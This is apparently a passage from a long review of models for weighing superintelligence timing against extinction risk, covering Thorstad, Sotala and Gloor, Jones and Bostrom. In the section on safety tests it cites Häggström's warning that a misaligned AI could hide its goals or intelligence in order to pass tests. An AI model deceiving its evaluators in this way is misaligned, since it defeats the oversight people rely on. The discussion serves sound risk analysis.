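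Slow safety progress has the opposite effect. If the launch risk fell by only 0.1% a year, waiting would lose more than it gained, and launching immediately at a 20% risk would be best. If the risk never fell, launching would be best in the model at any risk below 100%, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone. An impersonal view therefore supports waiting only when waiting makes the launch safer.

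The model also gives no weight to people who die while humanity as a whole survives. Nearly 1.9 billion people would die during the thirty-year wait at Bostrom's 2026 figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

### Whether the future is long enough

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that a civilisation that gets through the present danger will probably last for a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad showed that the value of reducing risk depends heavily on this assumption. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect five centuries of value, including the present one, if it survives this century. Removing this century's risk completely raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, so the gain is 20% of five centuries, or one century. At a risk of 1%, humanity can expect a hundred centuries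 if it survives this one, but removing the risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again one century.

Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, but this falls to five years if the risk remains at 20% a century. This is awkward for people who fear extinction most, because a higher continuing risk means a shorter expected future to save. Even if progress makes the value of each century grow with the square of its number, counting from the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

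Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to Bostrom's 2013 estimate. Bostrom had supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, about 10^16 lives in all. He inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must be below about two in a million in every century. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. One generation can reduce the risks of its own time but has little control over those its descendants will face a million centuries later.

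Thorstad also objected to counting the people a region could support instead of those likely to live there. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He cited a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman.

The main reply is that the present danger may be temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend only, and who should do a great deal to survive it. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year would do better to enjoy the time left. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, but only a tenth of one century if the danger lasts fifty centuries.

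Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will reduce the risk so sharply. For example, uniting the world's nations would make governments consider everyone's safety, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so the problem would become at most twenty times as important to their governments. In a footnote, though, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage all other risks. This possibility matters most for the singularity, and Binder's model assumes it.

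Even without that assumption, Thorstad's arithmetic gives little support to haste. Suppose a successful launch makes life vastly better but leaves a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, or about 0.22% a year. The timing rule then gives a best launch risk of 2.2% and a wait of about 22 years. If success made humanity no safer and life no better, there would be no reason to launch. Thorstad's objection is much stronger against the claim that reducing existential risk matters astronomically more than reducing poverty.

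His point about population could make delay a greater loss. At today's birth rate, about four billion people would be born during a thirty-year wait, a sizeable share of the twenty or thirty billion in the projection. But Bostrom's larger estimate concerned digital minds, whose numbers need not follow human birth rates. Thorstad agrees that a digital population programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space.

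### Tiny chances of vast value

Supporters of Bostrom's argument do not need to be sure that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. By Thorstad's own formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth about 160 centuries on average. The problem is that the same reasoning works with ever smaller probabilities, as long as the imagined future grows to match. One chance in 10^20 of securing a single century with 10^38 lives is worth 10^18 lives on average, far more than the certainty of saving everyone now alive.

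Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many consider it a reason to reject simple averaging. Thorstad lists it as a separate objection, citing work by Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, but does not rely on it. The objection applies to Bostrom's strongest statement, that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens. It also applies to the case of a donor whose gift might reduce the risk by one part in a trillion.

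The objection is much weaker when applied to the choice between launching now and launching later. In the thirty-year example, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million would still wait, and so would someone who thinks the future is worth only a few centuries. The objection would become serious if the launch risk were already tiny, or if further safety work could hardly change it.

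### Futures worse than extinction

Binder's model counts every failed launch as extinction, with a value of zero. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that some failures would be much worse. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They point out that people regard some lives as worse than death. In one survey, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients said that relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death.

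A superintelligence could cause such suffering without being cruel. It might build worker programs that feel pain if pain directed their behaviour efficiently. It might run detailed simulations of people to study psychology, without caring what they went through. Sotala and Gloor also imagine a utilitarian machine that takes Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost each second literally. The machine might settle space with robots that suffer if painless ones would take longer to design.

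To include such outcomes, let success be worth 1, extinction 0, and the average failed launch −c. The formula for acceptable risk then implies that launching is better than extinction only if p is below 1/(1 + c). The best launch risk in the thirty-year example also falls by a factor of 1 + c. If c is 9, it drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the wait grows from 30 to 53 years.

The change is greater when safety work makes no progress. With c at 0, launching at a fixed risk of 20% was better than waiting for some other disaster. With c at 9, the same launch is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so never launching is better even if humanity eventually dies out. People who give more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness will choose a higher c. Some of them see nothing bad in happy people never being born, so they don't count Bostrom's 10^38 missing lives as a loss, though they would object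 to creating the same number of miserable lives.

How much this matters depends on how likely such outcomes are, and there are reasons for optimism. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably make life there at least minimally worth living. Sotala and Gloor answer that a civilisation able to do this might not do it, and give the example of factory farming, which grew with technology. They also report Ben West's reply that people are cruel mostly when cruelty is convenient. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from farms, the suffering on farms could end without anyone becoming kinder. Carl Shulman argues that advanced civilisations would be more likely to deliberately create intense pleasure than intense suffering, so even a slight preference for kindness could make pleasure outweigh suffering overall. His argument requires that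 pleasure and suffering take the same resources to produce and matter equally.

Refusing to build superintelligence would not remove the danger either. Economic competition could fill the future with miserable workers, and better technology could give sadists more victims. Sotala and Gloor think that an aligned superintelligence might be the best protection against both, and that most alignment work reduces the risk of suffering as well as extinction. Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk still applies, since a future full of misery also counts as an existential catastrophe.

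Yet lowering the probability of catastrophe does not always improve the expected outcome. A machine that has learned human values almost correctly might keep vast numbers of people alive in terrible conditions, which would be worse than the deaths that a machine that ignores people may cause. If success is worth 1, extinction 0 and this worse outcome −100, a launch with a 20% risk of failure, where one failure in a hundred leads to the worse outcome, has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If safety work halves the risk to 10% but raises the share of failures that lead to the worse outcome to one in ten, the expected value falls to 0.9 − 1, or −0.1.

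Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend planning for alignment to fail. A machine could have a simpler fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They also describe a proposal by Yudkowsky to avoid giving a machine a complete description of human values. Such a description would give the machine information it would otherwise lack about what people most want to avoid, and a single reversed sign could make it start maximising those things.

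## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

In his 2003 argument, Bostrom weighed delay against catastrophe and barely considered wealth, yet abundance is a large part of what people hope for from the singularity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much risk of extinction that abundance would be worth. He started from how much people will pay to avoid a small chance of death, which governments already use when they write safety rules.

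### When to switch off the AI

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow quickly but might kill everyone. Let g be the yearly growth rate and δ the yearly chance of extinction while the AI runs. An imaginary planner who wants to maximize total welfare chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

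Let c be consumption per person, with today's level as 1, and let u(c) be the value to a person of living for a year at that level, with death as 0. After T years c is exp(gT), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−δT). The planner maximises

exp(−δT) × u(exp(gT)).

Differentiating with respect to T shows that it is worth running the AI a little longer as long as

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c),

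where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The left side is the gain from growth, and the right side is the expected loss of life. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule. The planner should switch the AI off when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. The average American consumes $40,000 a year, so v starts at about 6.

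Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so nobody should switch the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of two.

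How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption comes to add less to a person's welfare, which economists measure with a parameter called risk aversion, or γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Jones's starting value then gives u(c) = 6 + ln c, and v(c) has the same formula. For v to reach 10, ln c must rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. When γ is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

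| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. With logarithmic utility, this value has no upper limit, so enough growth can compensate for a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

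### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model uses a single risk at the moment of adoption instead of a yearly risk that stops when people switch the AI off. This describes the singularity better, because most of the danger may come at launch. The model also allows for an immediate jump to infinite consumption, the most extreme success possible.

With γ at 2, success is worth 7 a year and extinction 0. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, not building AI is worth 6, and the acceptable risk is (7 − 6)/(7 − 0), or 14%. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes not building it worth more and halves the acceptable risk to 7%. Someone who accepts these figures should agree that the singularity is desirable only if it is guided safely, provided that guidance lowers the probability of catastrophe from, say, 20% to 2%.

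The result changes if AI also helps people live longer. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

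When γ is 2 or 3, doubling the length of life matters far more than infinite wealth. A second car adds less than the first, but in this model a person's 150th year is as good as their 50th, apart from a discount for coming later. Deaths and discounting together shrink the value of the future by 2% a year without AI and by 1.5% with it. The future is therefore worth a third more with AI, and a 25% risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain. The 20% unguided risk in the example is now below the limit, so the "only if" half of the conditional claim fails. Bostrom reached much higher limits in 2026 by assuming far longer lives.

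Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. If the future's value shrinks by only 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, the future with longer lives is about eleven times as valuable, and the acceptable risk exceeds 90% even when γ is 3. If AI does not reduce deaths, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% when γ is 2, and eventually to zero.

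The 90% figure depends partly on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean that the population grows faster forever. In another example, the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, so the population doubles only once. A planner who doesn't discount the future would then accept a 50% risk. Both examples compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could wait for a safer AI and still get the longer lives, they would have much less reason to accept such a risk.

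### How quickly wealth stops mattering

Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because many economists use them and partly because he dislikes what follows if γ is 1 or less, which is that a planner should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise consider it realistic that utility has a ceiling. They find that a planner who cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero may then prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. This result reverses only if utility has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

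But some evidence points to a lower γ. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari cites studies finding that when income rises by 1%, the value people place on their own lives rises by about 0.5 to 1%. With v at 6, that implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8, a range in which utility has no ceiling.

Applying such a value to Jones's first model gives an absurd result. If γ is 0.5, growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the planner never switches the AI off. Humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 years, but the planner would still want to continue because wealth would grow faster than the chance of enjoying it shrinks. Fanaticism raises the same difficulty for Bostrom's 2003 argument. The studies also compare people with ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about consumption 55 times higher.

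The formula with γ at 2 also has a problem at low levels of consumption. It implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. The case for AI depends on both the very poor and the extremely rich, and a formula that fits average Americans may therefore be wrong about both groups.

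### Who gains and who decides

Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people. With γ at 2, growth at 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want the AI to run for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average would not want it to run at all, because they value a year of life at 13 years of consumption, which is above the limit of 10. A planner who uses the average would run it for 4.5 years, which is too short for the first person and too long for the second.

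These figures also assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A worker who loses a job to the AI and gets no share of its profits has no consumption growth, and so no reason to accept any extinction risk. Lashkari lists mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power among disasters that people would survive. Jones's models include none of these disasters, so they may overstate what ordinary people would gain from an AI that does not kill anyone.

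The models are also vague about whether future people count. In the second model, the discount rate and the birth rate matter only through the difference between them, which Jones sets at 1%. A planner who discounts at 1% and ignores everyone not yet born would accept the same risk as one who discounts at 2% and counts the people born each year at a birth rate of 1%. The person-affecting and impersonal views can therefore agree in this model simply because of the rates chosen.

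Jones also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

### Whether stopping is safe or even possible

The first model assumes that people can switch the AI off whenever they like. Growiec and Prettner expect that companies and governments will hand over more decisions to machines, because they would lose money and market share if they waited for humans to decide, and that people could not reverse this. Extinction might then come long after a successful launch, either because risk had built up unnoticed or because the machines had acquired a new ability. If so, surviving the first year would not prove that people had escaped extinction, and counting only a single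 risk at launch would understate the danger.

A different objection, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), is that models of this kind treat technological stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further progress can make people safer by providing technical solutions and by making societies rich enough to want to spend more on safety. The rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is then usually above zero and may be high.

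Suppose, in Jones's second model, that humanity faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a successful AI removes it. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 7% to about 12%. This argument favours technologies that reduce other dangers, but a more powerful AI might not be one of them.

Jones mentions that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden (2024) added this possibility to the first model, along with 2% growth when the AI is off. In a case close to logarithmic utility, adding this growth alone cut the best running time from 37 years to 15. He then considered a six-month pause that would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved the outcome only when γ was low and either the risk fell to 0.9% or the planner discounted the future lightly.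 Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighed the gain in safety. Houlden later found an error in his calculation of the best length of pause, and in the corrected version pausing is best in more cases.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that someone would develop advanced AI and asked what share of national income should go towards reducing the danger. He began with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up about 4% of a year's GDP through reduced economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States' annual GDP per person.

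In Jones's main example, AI carries a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones calculates that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive now, and including an equal number of future people raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero, mainly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

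These figures don't fit easily with Jones's value of life. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 each. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. If all ten years are counted, the best choice at a 1% risk is to spend nothing. But Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. Very large budgets therefore make sense only if the risk is several percent or safety work achieves more for the money.

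In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes. They think democracies cannot base such policies on the value of the far future, because that reasoning would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

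Governments have so far paid much less to avoid extinction than these calculations recommend. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimated that about $3 billion of American spending on deflecting asteroids had reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by roughly 1 in 80,000. For 340 million people, that implies a value of about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses. Voters may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, which fits the second explanation better.

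Safety spending also benefits countries that pay nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its own AI development, other countries might take greater risks to capture the economic gains. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, since each may think that the race will continue without it and that it would be safer than its rivals. He has suggested taxing the specialised chips that run AI to fund safety research. A tax in one country would help fund that research, but it would also give companies a reason to build elsewhere.

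## Bostrom's 2026 argument for accepting high risk to save people now alive

In Jones's models, an AI that doubled lifespans could justify a risk of extinction above 25% even when extra wealth was worth little. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom assumed that superintelligence could extend life to well over a thousand years, and asked how much risk people now alive should accept in return. He favours much more haste than he did in his 2003 paper, mainly because he no longer counts future generations.

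### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day and will probably die within months. With surgery, the patient may die on the operating table or may live for many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence sometimes use, because anyone can survive Russian roulette by refusing to play. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, so refusing to build it does not keep anyone alive for long.

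Unlike a patient's death in surgery, a failed launch might leave nobody alive. Bostrom deliberately sets this difference aside by adopting a person-affecting view. He also limits himself to what he calls mundane considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish once they accepted that superintelligence was possible. This excludes the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that people live in a simulation, and dealings with aliens. He thinks these matters are important, but that including them from the start would obscure simpler points.

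### How a 97% risk can lengthen life

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, since people worldwide live to about 73 and their median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, new medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

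(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or when p is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is 97%.

The limit rises to 98.6% if each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now. If medicine adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit falls to 33%, or 67% if all 60 years are twice as good.

In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on the strength of this model. Taken at face value, the figure refutes the claim that the singularity is desirable only if it is guided safely, for all but the most extreme pessimists. But the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. It doesn't account for who gets the extra years, and it counts a person's thousandth year as equal to their fiftieth. It also leaves out the option of launching later. Even if an unguided launch may be better than none, it could still be much worse than a guided launch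 a few years afterwards.

### When to stop waiting

To add the option of waiting, let m0 be the yearly chance of death before the launch and m1 the much lower chance after a successful one. Let p be the current probability of catastrophe, and let safety work reduce it at a continuous rate r. Suppose people who could launch now wait a short time dt.

They gain dt years of ordinary life. Safety work also lowers the catastrophe probability by r × p × dt, and success is worth 1/m1 years of life. Against this, each person dies during the wait with probability m0 × dt and misses a launch worth (1 − p)/m1 years. Waiting therefore raises life expectancy as long as

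1 + rp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1.

Multiplying both sides by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

People should wait until the risk has fallen to the value on the right and then launch. With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1,400 and r at 10% a year, that value is 19.4%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches it in about three and a half months. Bostrom's table gives 8.1 months because he takes 10% a year to mean that exactly a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5%.

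With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait for future generations was 30 years. The two rules are almost identical except for which deaths count. Humanity as a whole loses by waiting only if something destroys it before the launch, which had a 0.1% chance of happening each year in that example, whereas an individual in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Waiting 30 years would cut the life expectancy of people now alive from 1,120 years to about 680, because more than half of them would die before the launch.

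This exaggerates how quickly people die. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, so an average of 40 remaining years implies a death rate of 2.5% a year from the first day. Most deaths actually come late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year, and at that rate less than a quarter of people would die during a 30-year wait. The rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision, so with m0 at 0.75%, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes more than eleven years. The death rate would rise as the present population aged, so the best wait is probably closer to ten years, which is much less than 30 years but much more than a few months.

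One commenter complained that 1,400 years looked like a number chosen to produce the result, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. The best wait would fall only from 8.1 months to about five months if success gave people a billion years, but it would rise to almost eleven years if success added only 20 years.

In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety progress is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to remove most of the risk soon. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If it falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and if it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years.

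### Discounting, better lives and the value of added years

Bostrom then changed how the model values extra years. The waits below are his and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The second column follows from the same assumptions and shows the risk below which launching at once is better than never launching. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Limit for launching at once instead of never | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
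|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Added years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the highest acceptable risk. Someone who cares 3% less about each successive year values 1,400 years of life at about 33 years now, and 40 years at about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, so a 50% risk that never falls is too high to accept. Discounting has much less effect on how long to wait, because people still die during the wait.

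Impatience can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch, depending on how much life improves afterward. At a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after a successful launch is only as good as before. If life is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner.

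But even an extremely good life after the launch would not justify every level of risk. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the highest risk at which people should launch immediately approaches 34% as the quality of life after the launch rises without limit. Someone who faces a 50% risk should therefore wait more than three and a half years, however good that life would be, because a safer launch makes them more likely to live it.

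Finally, Bostrom allows for the possibility that each added year is worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once, which suggests that they don't value twice as many years twice as much. He adjusts the number of years for quality, discounts it, and raises the result to the power 1 − γ. This γ measures risk aversion about length of life, whereas Jones's measured risk aversion about consumption. Studies in health economics typically give an exponent between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom uses 0.74 (γ = 0.26) in his main calculation.

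Without discounting, someone with a γ of 0.26 and 40 years left would accept the coin toss only if winning gave them at least 102 years. Yet the 97% limit falls only to 93%, because 1,400 years is much more than 40. Researchers cannot observe how people value a thousandth year of life, so applying this γ to such long lives is a large extrapolation. If the value of a long life had a ceiling, as the value of consumption did in some of Jones's models, the limit could be far lower.

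### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not sharply separate from superintelligence) is ready to deploy. The second is a deliberate pause before its large-scale release.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how the final one will work. Once it exists, they can run it in confinement, look for faults and use its abilities to speed up their own research. Progress slows later as the easy problems run out. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that.

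If AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, the best pause before launch in Bostrom's model is 1.3 years, and the launch carries a risk of about 20%. If people could also speed up the five years before AGI, the best choice in the model would be to skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. This raises the launch risk to about 26% but brings the launch forward by five years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

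The exact lengths of these pauses deserve little trust. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's table last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when he assumed safety progress would slow down. He offers no measurements to support those times or the rates of progress between them. His more general advice is more reliable, because it assumes only that a month of research on the finished system achieves more than a month of research beforehand. Even that assumption could be wrong if the important problems needed decades of theory, or if the finished system was too dangerous to study.

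The world may also change during the pause. Bostrom thinks systems close to AGI could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately and carries an 80% risk, doubling the ordinary death rate cuts the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years. If medicine instead lowered death rates before the launch to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would grow to 18 years, or to 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

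Some commenters thought Bostrom had given such alternatives too little attention. One wanted him to estimate the chance that biotechnology would extend life without AGI, instead of treating this as a variation on the main model. Another suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, which might save those who died during a long pause. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. But he noted that longevity research had moved slowly, and that almost nobody uses cryonics even though existing methods might already preserve people well enough.

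Bostrom also considers who could carry out a pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts present leads at a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause in many of his scenarios. A race to AGI would probably shorten them further, and could leave no developer able to slow down once it got there. If rivals are level, he suggests a temporary agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

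He also warns that pauses can backfire. A premature pause may use up public patience, and a ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Computer hardware may keep improving during a pause, making progress more explosive afterward. A temporary ban could become permanent. A commenter replied that most of these examples describe pauses that fail, and that an effective agreement would restrict hardware and research as well.

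### What safety tests add

The models so far assume that people know the probability of catastrophe. Bostrom then drops this assumption and supposes that the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. In this model, researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe.

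By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers this estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, instead of setting a date in advance. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer wait so long for systems that turn out to be fairly safe.

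These gains depend on tests that a dangerous system cannot cheat. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its intelligence. The most dangerous systems might then pass most often, so repeated passes would be no reason to launch. Bostrom adds that the people in charge must also be willing and able to stop the launch after a bad result.

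### Why the old, sick and poor should want an earlier launch

An average hides large conflicts of interest between people. Under the waiting rule, if the risk from launching falls by 10% a year, someone so old or ill that they have a 10% chance of dying each year should favor launching immediately at any risk below about 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If only survival counts, that person gains nothing from launching now and should prefer to wait until their risk of death starts rising with age.

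As in Jones's models, poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, and the same is true of unhappy people. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He concludes that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier date than his main models imply.

The conclusion depends partly on what makes someone badly off. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients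 aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

All of this assumes that the poor receive the treatment. A commenter observed that the extra years might go only to billionaires. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else lived as long as they do now, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the acceptable risk would be close to zero. Bostrom considers how the launch date affects different groups but leaves most other questions about who benefits outside his paper. This omission especially weakens his claim about the poor, because an earlier launch helps them only if they share in its results.

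### What people want besides a long life

In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Counting these wishes is consistent with a person-affecting view, because the people who have them are alive now.

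Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He thought AI could explain the world to people who already find most of their technology mysterious. He wrote that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. This is his least satisfying answer, because if living people hold that wish, leaving it out makes his analysis incomplete even on its own terms.

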